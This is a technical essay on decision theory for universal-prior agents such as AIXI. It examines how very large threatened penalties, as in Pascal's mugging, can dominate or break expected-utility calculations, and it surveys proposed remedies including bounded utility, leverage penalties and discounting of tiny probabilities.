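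For sequences that the predictors only watch, this is mostly correct. If both see nothing but ones, each will eventually give a very small probability to a zero ever appearing. (The theorem doesn't say how soon, and the slow tail of later triggers means that no computable schedule can promise it.)

When agents act, merging concerns only what they observe under the policy they follow. Suppose one agent gives the program that punishes the first Right a weight of $2^{-40}$ relative to p, and another gives it $2^{-10}$. Both go Left a million times and see the same rewards. They now agree about everything that will happen if they keep going Left. Their different weights don't affect these forecasts, because under that policy both agents give probability 0 to the event "the agent goes Right and loses N". But they still disagree about the danger of going Right by a factor of $2^{30}$, or about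 a billion.

Going Right once would show whether that particular program is correct. But the agent that gives the program more weight has more reason to stay on the Left, so it is less likely than the other agent to find out.

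## Compare the size of the penalty with its probability

How strongly an agent should avoid going Right also depends on how much it could lose there. In the 40-bit example, Left earns 0 under both programs, while Right earns 1 under the ordinary model p and −N under the punishing program. If p has a weight of 1 and the punishing program has a weight of $2^{-40}$, the expected value of going Right is

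$$\frac{1-2^{-40}N}{1+2^{-40}}$$

The denominator only rescales the weights, so it doesn't affect the sign. Right is better than Left when N is below $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 × 10¹². Above that, the agent goes Left, even though it is almost certain that Right would earn 1.

It takes very few bits to specify a penalty this large. The example set aside 10 bits for N. The number $2^{64}$ has 65 binary digits, but it is also $2^{2^6}$, and the Elias delta code writes the number 6 in 5 bits. That leaves 5 bits for the instruction to raise 2 to a power twice. (This split is as made up as the rest of the 40 bits.) The expected loss is then

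$$2^{64}\times 2^{-40}=2^{24}$$

or about 17 million, against a gain of 1.

Whoever writes the program gains even more by threatening a larger penalty, because the penalty grows much faster than the program's probability falls. A typical exponent near 1,000,000 takes 28 bits to write, 23 more than the number 6. The extra bits make the program about 8 million times less probable, but they raise the penalty from $2^{64}$ to around $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$.

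### The same program with bounded rewards

Now suppose that all values have to lie between 0 and 1, as they do in Leike and Hutter's work. Take any hypothesis of posterior weight w, and let $V_{\text{rest}}$ be the value that the other hypotheses together give to an action. If the hypothesis itself gives that action the value $V_\nu$, the overall value is

$$(1-w)V_{\text{rest}}+wV_\nu = V_{\text{rest}}+w\,(V_\nu-V_{\text{rest}})$$

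The hypothesis therefore shifts the action's value by at most w times the range of possible values. With 40 extra bits and a range of 1, the shift is less than 10⁻¹². At worst, the punishing program makes Right worth 0, which lowers the agent's estimate of Right from 1 to a little over 0.999999999999. Left is still worth 0, so the agent goes Right.

The program can still change the decision when the two choices are nearly tied. If Left is worth 0.5 and Right is worth 0.5 + 10⁻¹³ under p, the threat lowers the value of Right by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the agent chooses Left. But if p is correct, the agent loses only 10⁻¹³ by choosing Left.

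AIXI's standard value function is bounded in this way. Wyeth and Hutter describe the usual set-up, in which the agent can receive only finitely many different percepts (an observation together with a reward) and the discount factors have a finite sum, so each reward and the discounted total stay within fixed limits. A program can't output a reward of $-2^{64}$ unless the designer included that number among the possible rewards.

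Discounting alone doesn't bound the total loss. With discount factors of $2^{-t}$, a program that gives a reward of $-4^t$ at step $t$ adds a discounted loss of $2^t$ at that step, and the sum of these losses grows without limit.

### Why a steeper simplicity penalty doesn't help

Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation builds large numbers much faster than exponents do. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is $3^{3^3}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below it.

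Programs for numbers like these can be very short. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the largest known outputs of programs in binary lambda calculus, a minimal programming language whose programs are self-delimiting. The table below shows some of these numbers, each multiplied by $2^{-L}$, where L is the length of the program that outputs it.

| Program length | Number | Number × $2^{-L}$ |
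|---|---|---|
| 34 bits | 65,536 | 0.000004 |
| 35 bits | 3↑↑3, or about 7.6 trillion | 222 |
| 36 bits | $2^{256}$, or about 10⁷⁷ | about 10⁶⁶ |
| 38 bits | $2^{65{,}536}$ | $2^{65{,}498}$ |
| 39 bits | 3↑↑4, which has about 3.6 trillion digits | still about 3.6 trillion digits |

The length of the rest of the punishing program makes little difference. If it takes another 30 bits, every entry in the last column becomes about a billion times smaller. The 35-bit number then contributes a negligible expected loss of 0.0000002, but the 36-bit number, just one bit longer, still contributes about 10⁵⁷.

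*The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026), a preprint, proves that a 49-bit program can output a number larger than Graham's number. Graham's number is the result of starting with n = 4 and, 64 times in a row, replacing n with the number written as two 3s with n arrows between them. An ordinary 64-bit integer can only reach about 18 quintillion.

Even a prior that falls faster than $2^{-L}$ can fail to offset the threat. Suppose a program of L bits gets a weight of $2^{-2^L}$. The 39 bits that specify 3↑↑4 give a weight of about 2 to the power of minus 550 billion, but 3↑↑4 is about 2 to the power of 12 trillion, so its size more than offsets its low weight. Including the 30 bits for the rest of the program reverses this. But with 40 bits for the number, the output reaches roughly 10↑↑↑16, so the threat again dominates.

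The same thing happens with every prior whose weights fall at a computable rate. The reason is the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (Aaronson, 2020) defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the first five values as 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. A team of mostly amateur mathematicians settled the fifth in 2024.

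For penalties, the more useful version is b(n), the largest number whose description length is at most n bits. Tromp describes Busy Beaver functions of this sort as a kind of inverse of Kolmogorov complexity. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a program that contains f and the number n can compute f(n) + 1. The program needs a fixed number of bits for f and about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits for n. Beyond some n, this total is always less than n, so b(n) is at least f(n) + 1. Aaronson proves the corresponding result for BB by counting states instead of bits.

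Suppose that a prior gives every program of L bits a weight of at least 1/f(L), for some computable f. Once n is large enough, some number with an n-bit description is greater than f(n), so multiplying it by the weight gives more than 1. The wrapper's extra 30 bits don't change this, because f(n + 30) is also computable. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) treats the Busy Beaver function as a dividing line, since no computer can compute any function that grows as fast or faster. A prior that offsets every penalty would therefore have to give some programs less weight than any computable rule allows.

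### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky first stated this problem for Solomonoff's prior in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is much more complicated than it sounds. It requires our world to be a simulation inside a larger one that can run enormous computations, and the stranger to have a way to communicate with someone there.

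Describing all of this takes bits, but far too few to offset the size of the penalty. Even 3↑↑4, which is tiny next to 3↑↑↑↑3, has about 3.6 trillion digits. If the stranger's story took a million bits to describe, multiplying by its probability would remove only about 300,000 of those digits. As Yudkowsky puts it, the utility of a Turing machine can grow much faster than its prior probability shrinks.

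The name refers to Pascal's Wager, in which Pascal argued for belief in God from the chance of an infinite reward. Yudkowsky thinks the Wager is easy to answer, because there are many possible gods with incompatible demands and all the infinities are the same size. With finite stakes, the threats and promises would have to cancel exactly, or the agent would act on any tiny difference left over. He would not pay the stranger himself, but he couldn't say which principle justified refusing. He worried that an AI built on an approximation of Solomonoff's method would act on the result of the calculation, even though a person would dismiss the threat.

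The punishing program poses the same threat as the stranger, but nobody has to state it. Before anyone speaks, an agent with a universal prior already gives weight to programs that kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the agent keeps its five dollars, and to programs that kill them if it hands the money over. The stranger's words are evidence that may change the relative weight of these two kinds of program.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009, *Analysis*) retells the story as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times its contents the next day. Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his promise. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's contents, Pascal replies that such a large repayment is much less likely than a small one.

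The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That is worth 100 days in expectation, or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal values every extra day equally, with no upper limit and no discount for delay, so he hands over the wallet.

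Pascal's first reply would have protected him if he had kept to it. If the probability always falls at least as fast as the promise grows, no promise is large enough to be worth the wallet. He gave this up when he named a single probability for every promise the mugger might make. Bostrom's dialogue doesn't mention Solomonoff's prior, but an agent with a simplicity prior can't use Pascal's first reply, even if it negotiates more carefully than he did and never names a probability. Its probabilities depend on how long a number takes to describe and hardly at all on how large the number is.

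### De Blanc's theorem

So far, each threat has been a single large term in the expected-value sum. De Blanc (2007) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that when utilities are unbounded, the whole sum usually does not converge.

In de Blanc's model, the agent picks a natural number as its input, and the environment, an unknown function, returns a natural number. These numbers can stand for anything, such as actions and their results. The agent has tested finitely many inputs and is now considering an untested one, k. De Blanc makes two main assumptions.

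- **The probabilities have a computable floor.** Every computable function that agrees with all the tested inputs is a hypothesis. Given a program's position in a list of all programs, an algorithm can compute a positive number that the hypothesis's probability never falls below. The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable.
- **The utilities have an unbounded computable floor.** There is a computable function Ū, with no upper limit on its absolute value, such that |U(y)| is at least |Ū(y)| for every outcome y.

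Solomonoff's prior satisfies the first assumption because storing n takes so few bits that program number n has a weight of at least a constant divided by $n(\log_2 n)^2$. Any unbounded computable utility function satisfies the second because it can serve as its own floor.

The proof starts with a variant of the Busy Beaver function. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs produces on input k, leaving out those that never finish. De Blanc shows that B(j) exceeds every computable function f infinitely often. Suppose it didn't. Then adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own position in the list, so for some s, program number s outputs F(s) on every input. This program is one of the first s programs, so B(s) is at least F(s), a contradiction.

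The next step turns large numbers into hypotheses. For each program n, construct a hypothesis $H_n$ that works as follows:

1. If the input is one that the agent has tested, return the result that the agent observed.
2. Otherwise, run program n on k to get a number m, search for the first outcome y with |Ū(y)| ≥ m, and return y.

The search always succeeds because Ū is unbounded. If program n finishes on input k, then $H_n$ is a legitimate hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen and assigns a utility of size at least m to the untested input. $H_n$ is a punishing program if that utility is negative and a bribe if it is positive.

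An algorithm can write $H_n$ once it is given n, so it can also compute the floor on the probability of $H_n$. Let r(j) be 1 divided by the lowest floor among the first j of these hypotheses, rounded up. Since r is computable, B(j) ≥ r(j) for infinitely many j. For any such j, let n be the program that produced the output B(j). Then

$$|U(H_n(k))|\;\ge\;B(j)\;\ge\;r(j)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{P(H_n)}$$

where $P(H_n)$ is the probability of $H_n$. Multiplying through by $P(H_n)$ gives

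$$P(H_n)\,|U(H_n(k))|\ge 1$$

This is the size of one term in the expected utility of k. B(j) grows without limit, so each program can supply B(j) for only finitely many j, and the series must have infinitely many such terms. The terms of a convergent series shrink to 0, so this series doesn't converge. But if utility is bounded, the sum can never exceed the bound. The expected utilities of a computable utility function therefore converge exactly when the function is bounded.

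A simpler argument gives the same result for Solomonoff's prior. An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, considers programs with the agent's past observations written into them, followed by m↑↑↑m happy lives. Specifying m adds about log₂ m bits, so the weight falls roughly like 1/m while the payoff grows like m↑↑↑m. These programs alone make the expected-utility sum diverge. De Blanc needed a Busy Beaver function because he allowed any computable floor on the probabilities, including one that falls faster than m↑↑↑m grows.

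A comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* points out that a single hypothesis can make expected utility infinite if it involves chance. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is $2^n$ if the first heads comes on toss $n$, which has probability $2^{-n}$, so each $n$ adds 1 to the expected payoff and the total is infinite. A short program can run this gamble by choosing a target utility at random and then searching for an outcome at least that good. The universal prior gives this program a positive weight, and an infinite value times any positive weight is still infinite.

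### Repeated interaction

In the 2007 model, the agent makes one choice and a tested input always gives the same result. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts and observes in repeated cycles, as AIXI does. Utility in this setting depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. It is "computably unbounded from above" if an algorithm can take finite opening segments and compute lower bounds on utility that hold for every continuation, with no limit on how high these bounds go.

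If the utility function is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is either −∞ or undefined. If both are true, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The environments in the proof replay the agent's history and then produce a fixed sequence of perceptions with enormous utility, whatever the agent does. They cancel out when policies are compared one environment at a time, because every policy gets the same utility in them. But with only a few more bits, a program can make the sequence depend on the agent's next action, so that going Right leads to the enormous utility and going Left leads to some ordinary sequence. By the same argument, the differences between the two actions also include infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so their sum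 does not converge either.

De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions, as if people cared about how their families appear to them and not about the families themselves. This assumption limits what the theorem covers, but the punishing program works through rewards, which the agent perceives.

### One dominant threat, or no answer at all

Large penalties can therefore cause two separate problems. In the Left/Right example with N = $2^{64}$, the calculation works: Right is worth about −17 million and Left is worth 0, so the agent goes Left. The problem here is that the choice depends entirely on a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion. The agent would still go Left if the ordinary reward for Right were a million.

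Bounding utility prevents one threat from dominating the choice only if the bound is low enough relative to the weights. If utilities can range from $-2^{64}$ to $2^{64}$, de Blanc's theorem guarantees that every sum has a value, but the 40-bit threat still controls the choice.

When the sum diverges, expected utility no longer gives the agent a reason to go Left. Suppose the terms alternate between +1 and −1. Adding them in that order gives totals that switch between 1 and 0 forever. Taking two positive terms for every negative one gives totals that grow without limit. The hypotheses have no natural order, so the agent can't use any of these totals as the value of going Right. Likewise, the mugger doesn't reliably get the wallet, because expected utility favours neither paying nor refusing.

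If all the large utilities have the same sign, the sum may at least be infinite, but this isn't much better. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that a St Petersburg gamble, a half chance of playing it, and a version with every payoff doubled all have the same infinite expected value. An agent that compares only expected values is indifferent between them, even though the doubled version is better however the coin lands.

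Replacing the sum with another rule runs into trouble too. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* assumes only that the agent has preferences between gambles. Suppose that $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_4, \ldots$ are outcomes such that the agent would always give up one of them for an even chance of $X_0$ or the next on the list. (This is what happens if each is more than twice as good as the last, measured from $X_0$.) Now consider the gamble

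$$X_\infty=\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac14X_1+\tfrac18X_2+\tfrac1{16}X_4+\cdots$$

where the fractions are probabilities. Replace each outcome with the even chance that the agent prefers to it. Every part of the gamble has improved, so the new gamble should be better. But the replacements give $X_0$ a total probability of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ⋯ = 1/2, $X_1$ a probability of 1/4, $X_2$ a probability of 1/8, and so on. This is $X_\infty$ again, so the agent prefers it to itself. Anyone who keeps unbounded utilities has to give up the principle that improving every part of a gamble improves the whole, at least for gambles with infinitely many parts, or else stop ranking gambles like $X_\infty$ at all.

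### Why more data doesn't help

More observations could in principle weaken a dominant threat. With N = $2^{64}$, the agent would need evidence that made the punishing program $2^{24}$ times less probable relative to p. As before, going Left provides no such evidence, and going Right without being punished does not rule out programs that punish a later try.

These programs are somewhat longer and therefore less probable, but their penalties can easily be large enough to compensate. A program that punishes the 128th try, after 127 safe ones, has to store the number 128, which takes 14 bits in the delta code. Suppose the rest of the program takes 40 bits, as before. Changing the 6 in $2^{2^6}$ to a 7 raises the penalty to $2^{128}$ and adds no bits, since the delta code writes both numbers in 5 bits. The expected loss from the next try is then $2^{128}\times 2^{-54}=2^{74}$, far more than the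 17 million that the agent faced at the start.

Data can't make a divergent sum converge either. De Blanc's 2007 theorem already accounts for tested inputs, since every $H_n$ returns the agent's observed results. Testing k would settle the result for k, but the sum would still diverge for every untested input. In the repeated model, the agent never runs out of untested situations, because each new choice comes after a longer history.

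A longer history takes more bits to store, but any finite history adds only a fixed number of bits, and the large utilities can grow large enough to outweigh them. De Blanc also shows that conditioning on the agent's history never lowers the weights of the environments in his proof, because they give that history a probability of 1. Each term that was at least 1 before conditioning is therefore still at least 1 afterwards.

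## Decide how to answer very large penalties

When the penalty is $2^{64}$ and the punishing program has 40 extra bits, an agent that maximizes expected utility goes Left, because an expected loss of about 17 million outweighs a gain of 1. That looks like the wrong choice. To get the agent to go Right, we have to change the probabilities, the utilities or the rule that combines them, and each change proposed so far causes another problem.

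### Do opposite programs cancel?

The easiest response is to leave the calculation unchanged. For every program that punishes Right with −N, another rewards Right with +N. If both have exactly 40 extra bits, the two terms cancel and Right is worth 1 again.

Now suppose the rewarding program is one bit longer. It has half the weight of the punishing program, so the expected loss that remains is

$$2^{64}\times\bigl(2^{-40}-2^{-41}\bigr)=2^{23}$$

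or about 8.4 million. Half of the threat is still standing. To bring the remainder below the gain of 1, the two weights would have to agree to within about one part in 17 million. With a penalty of 3↑↑4, they would have to agree to about 3.6 trillion decimal places. And if the rewarding program happens to be the shorter one, the agent goes Right for an equally bad reason.

A designer can make the lengths match by choosing a suitable universal machine. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where they tested agents on randomly generated programs in a very small programming language. They used the first bit of each program to decide whether to negate its rewards, so that agents acting at random would score zero on average, which gives a natural baseline.

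Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove that universal machines with this symmetry exist. They start with an ordinary universal machine and require every program to begin with a one-bit keyword, POS or NEG. The machine runs the rest of the program as usual after POS, and with the sign of every reward reversed after NEG. With a suitable encoding of histories, every environment then has exactly the same description length as its mirror image, which they call its dual.

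Unfortunately, the dual reverses the agent's past rewards as well as its future ones. This makes no difference if the agent has only ever gone Left and received zeros. The dual of the punishing program then fits the history and rewards Right with N, which cancels the threat exactly. But the dual of p also fits the history, and it gives −1 for Right where p gives 1. These cancel too, so the agent loses its ordinary reason to go Right along with the threat. Alexander and Hutter show more generally that, before any data, every agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on a symmetric machine, whether it always goes Left or always goes Right.

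But if the agent has received even one reward of 1, the duals of p and of the punishing program do not fit its history, because both give −1 at that point. The punishing program still fits, and the symmetry no longer guarantees a program of the same length to offset it.

A designer could instead put the sign inside the wrapper, so that −N and +N always take the same number of bits. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that evidence would upset even an exact balance in the prior. When a stranger offers to save people for five dollars, the evidence will favour either "he will save them" or "he will kill them" at least slightly, and if the stakes are high enough, a slight difference is enough to decide the choice. In the Left/Right example, evidence that favours the punishing program over its opposite by one part in a million leaves an expected loss of about 17.

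The order of addition can also matter. Alexander and Hutter avoid this problem by only allowing environments in which every agent's expected total reward lies between −1 and 1, so their sum is the same in any order. Without some restriction like this, the series doesn't converge, as de Blanc showed, and pairing each program with its opposite is only one of many ways to add it up.

Yudkowsky accepted cancellation for Pascal's Wager, where many possible gods offer infinite rewards. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, doubts that cancellation works even there. He thinks it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities of infinite value matched exactly in every case. If they don't, an agent that acts on even the smallest chance of infinite value should spend its time looking for tiny differences between them.

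### Bounded utility

A limit on utilities is more reliable because it doesn't need any coincidence. The earlier limit, posterior weight w times the range of utilities, applies to the value of one action, but a decision depends on the difference between two. Let $D_{\text{rest}}$ be the amount by which Right beats Left under all the other hypotheses, and $D_\nu$ the same difference under the adversarial hypothesis. The overall difference is

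$$(1-w)\,D_{\text{rest}}+w\,D_\nu$$

If the utilities have range R, then $D_\nu$ is at least −R. The hypothesis can therefore turn the agent away from Right only if

$$D_{\text{rest}}\le\frac{wR}{1-w}$$

So the threat works only when the choice was already close, and an agent that gives in to a false threat loses at most the amount on the right-hand side. The derivation also holds for any collection of hypotheses with total weight w, so the designer doesn't have to identify the adversarial ones individually. These limits are a reason to use a bounded utility function, which de Blanc suggests as perhaps the simplest repair.

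The bound is hard to set. With w at $2^{-40}$, a gain of 1 outweighs the threatened penalty as long as R is below about 1.1 trillion. If some punishing programs have only 20 extra bits, R has to be below about a million. Protecting against short programs therefore requires a fairly low bound, which distorts ordinary choices with large stakes.

For example, suppose the agent cares about the number of lives it saves, n, and its utility function is

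$$u(n)=\frac{n}{n+1{,}000{,}000}$$

Utility never reaches 1. Saving a million lives gives 0.5, saving a billion gives about 0.999, and saving a trillion gives 0.999999. This agent would rather save a billion people for certain than have a 99.8% chance of saving a trillion, or any larger number. If losses follow the same curve with a minus sign, the agent takes extreme gambles to avoid large losses. It would accept a 99.8% chance of losing a trillion lives and a 0.2% chance of losing none, rather than lose a billion for certain. Raising the bound moves these choices to larger numbers, but also lets threats influence the agent's decisions more.

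Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that if value is bounded, events in remote regions of space and time can change which action is best, even though the agent cannot affect those events. Suppose the same u applies to the total number of happy lives in the universe, and the agent can either add a million lives for certain or take a 50% chance of adding four million. If nobody else exists, the safe option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4. If a billion people live happily in a distant galaxy, the gamble adds almost exactly twice as much expected value as the safe option, so the agent would have to study that galaxy before it could decide.

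The forum post *Concerns with difference making risk aversion* lists this dependence among the drawbacks of bounded utility. It also lists drawbacks of unbounded utility, including fanatical choices and, at least in principle, exposure to money pumps, which are series of trades that look attractive individually but together guarantee a loss.

AIXI's bound has a different drawback. AIXI adds up its rewards, so rewards it has already received don't change how it compares future ones. But it needs discounting to keep the total finite, and with discount factors of $2^{-t}$ it gives almost no weight to anything after the tenth step.

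A bound on utility also lets some muggings succeed. Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal $10^{18}$ happy days, and Pascal gave him a 1 in $10^{16}$ chance of delivering them. Suppose Pascal's utility levels off so that $10^{18}$ days gives him half of the maximum. The offer is then worth about 50 ordinary days instead of 100, and he still hands over a wallet worth one. A bound limits how much the mugger can gain by raising his offer, but Pascal can still be mugged if his probability is too high for the stakes the bound allows. Yudkowsky thinks the trouble with a simplicity prior starts at around two exponentiations, as in $10^{10^{100}}$. He doesn't see offers of $10^{18}$ days as the real problem, since he would be willing to give a stranger less than a 1 in $10^{18}$ chance of having such powers.

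### The choice between timid and reckless

Beckstead and Thomas show that some of these drawbacks are unavoidable. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that works with a probability of less than 1 in $10^{21}$, and he dies that night.

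Every theory of how to value such tickets must have at least one of three properties:

- **Timidity:** for some payoff, a slight reduction in its probability outweighs any increase in its size, however large.
- **Recklessness:** for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some finite payoff that would be better to have with that tiny probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

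The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory isn't timid, there is always a larger payoff that makes up for a slight reduction in probability. A finite number of slight reductions can bring the probability from 1 down to any positive number. (No threshold can stop them, because one slight reduction can land on the threshold and the next can go below it.) If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

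An agent that maximises expected value has timid preferences if the value of payoffs has an upper limit and reckless ones if it doesn't. If there is no limit, then for any certain payoff x and any probability p, some payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a chance p of getting it is better than x.

The same trilemma applies to losses, which are what matter for punishing programs. Escaping it with a bound requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than a limit on how good things can get, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

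Philosophers often discuss recklessness under the name of fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it for losses as well as gains. For any guaranteed bad outcome, a fanatical theory ranks some tiny chance of a far greater disaster as worse, and for any guaranteed good outcome, it ranks some tiny chance of a far greater benefit as better. One argument for fanaticism that he examines is that the alternatives depend in strange ways on remote parts of space and time, as in the example of the distant galaxy.

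Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent that gives any credence to a reckless theory becomes reckless itself if it applies expected utility to moral uncertainty in the usual way. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a bounded utility function and 1% confident in an unbounded one, and averages the two on a common scale. The 1% weight still leaves an expected loss of about 170,000 from going Right, so the agent goes Left.

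One response is to give up on the theory in cases like this. A blog post, *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), replies to Beckstead and Thomas that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. That may be reasonable for a person, who can fall back on judgement, but an agent that consists of a formula has nothing else to fall back on, so a designer would still need something to replace AIXI's formula.

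*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a different formal rule, stochastic dominance, particularly to handle tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. In the Left/Right example, Right is more likely than Left to yield at least 1, but Left is more likely to yield at least 0. Neither dominates, so the agent may go Right however large the penalty. However, the rule would also permit going Right if the chance of losing N were 99%. It can rule out more options once the agent includes its uncertainty about everything else that affects the outcome, because this can make one option dominate.

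### The leverage penalty

Beckstead and Thomas take the probabilities as given, but an agent might avoid the problem in practice if its prior made enormous stakes improbable enough. In *Pascal’s Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory, but called this a hack. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty with a better justification.

Hanson's argument starts from the fact that few people can decide the fate of very many others. Yudkowsky assumes, as rough limits, that at most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event and at most 10 events can settle any one person's fate. Then someone chosen at random has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people. The agent should therefore start with a probability of about 1/N, or less, that its own choice decides what happens to N people. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage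 penalty.

Suppose that the −N in the example stands for harm to N other people. The leverage penalty divides the punishing program's weight by about N, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{2^{-40}}{N}\times N=2^{-40}$$

whatever N is, and the agent goes Right.

The agent still needs the ordinary complexity penalty. If the probability of saving N people were exactly 1/N, every possible N would add one life to the expected total, and the sum would be infinite. Yudkowsky also imagines a customer who haggles with the mugger. Paying five dollars to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, at a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3, saves one life on average. The customer instead offers a penny to save one five-hundredth as many lives, which is 500 times as probable, so the expected number saved is still one.

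With both penalties, a program of length L contributes at most about $2^{-L}$, so the total is finite by Kraft's inequality. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that an algorithm can compute a lower bound on each hypothesis's probability. Here the probability depends on N, and to find N the algorithm would have to run the program, which may never finish.

#### Strong evidence for large stakes

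A penalty this severe might prevent an agent from ever learning that it could affect a great many people. Yudkowsky tests this with a mugger who offers to save a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) lives if a customer pays. The customer gives the claim a prior probability of one in a googolplex and refuses. The customer still refuses after the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky, because overcoming such a low prior would take more than a googol ($10^{100}$) bits of evidence, and no human can take in that much.

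In a second scene, a physicist finds a few simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, so they would have enormous leverage over the future. If the customer's reasoning is right, the equations must be wrong, however well they fit the data.

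For stakes within the known universe, the penalty causes much less trouble. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable galaxies could support about $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that this depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at around $10^{-68}$. But only about 226 bits of evidence would overcome this, and he estimates that human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Looking around the room therefore gives enough evidence, provided that hardly anyone except people on Earth has experiences like that.

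The agent can still act on evidence when the stakes are far greater. Suppose the mugger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives and then opens the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability that he is telling the truth rises to a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3, which is still negligible. But multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars, so the agent pays. It would also pay if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives. In the Left/Right example, the agent would switch to Left after about 40 bits of evidence for the punishing program, however large N was.

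Yudkowsky finds this behaviour sensible but the state of mind odd, since the customer pays while remaining almost certain the mugger is lying. If he saw the sky open himself, he would conclude that his prior was wrong and revise it. This breaks the rules of Bayesian updating, but he thinks that's acceptable for a reasoner with too little computing power to work out everything its assumptions imply. He admits he hasn't specified how an AI should do this, and describes the whole problem as wide open.

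#### What the penalty counts

It's also unclear whether the justification covers AIXI's rewards. Hanson counts people, but a reward of −N is one event that happens to one agent. Yudkowsky restates the argument in terms of causal nodes, the points in a network of causes and effects. In that version, a punishment that lasts for N cycles might count as N nodes, but a single reward of −N wouldn't. A designer could divide the weight by N anyway, but the agent would then disbelieve in large penalties simply because they were large.

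Another forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends a similar view. (The dogmatic solution is unrelated to Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.) It argues that, given results like Beckstead and Thomas's, the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that an agent whose credence falls as the stakes rise might still take some long-shot gambles, and that evidence of large effects could turn up later.

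Yudkowsky looked for a reality that a prior with both penalties would describe correctly. The best he found was a multiverse in which every program runs. Each program gets a share of reality that depends on its length, and divides that share among all the causal nodes inside it. He uses deliberately silly terms for this idea to show how confused he is about it.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

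The agent could instead keep its probabilities and utilities but ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Philosophers call this Nicolausian discounting, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Monton (2019) advocates it in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility*.

With a threshold of one in ten billion, the agent ignores the 40-bit punishing program and goes Right, whatever N is. The program keeps its prior weight, so if the agent then loses N, the program's probability rises to almost 1 and the agent takes it into account from then on. An agent that gave such programs a prior weight of zero would go on ignoring them even after the loss.

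Under a simplicity prior, a probability threshold also limits the length of the programs an agent considers. Suppose the agent ignores every punishing program with 34 or more extra bits but considers one with 33. With a penalty of $2^{64}$, that program produces an expected loss of $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, so shortening a threat by one bit can be enough for it to determine the agent's decision.

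The result also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose going Right has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, which could happen in 100,000 equally likely ways. Each way has a probability of one in 100 billion. An agent that lists the ways separately ignores all of them, even though it would take the disaster seriously if it listed it as one outcome. The universal prior divides possibilities very finely, since it counts every program as a separate hypothesis. In an extreme case, the agent ignores every possible outcome. For example, each sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of only $2^{-100}$, so an agent that lists them separately would ignore them all, even though one of them has to happen.

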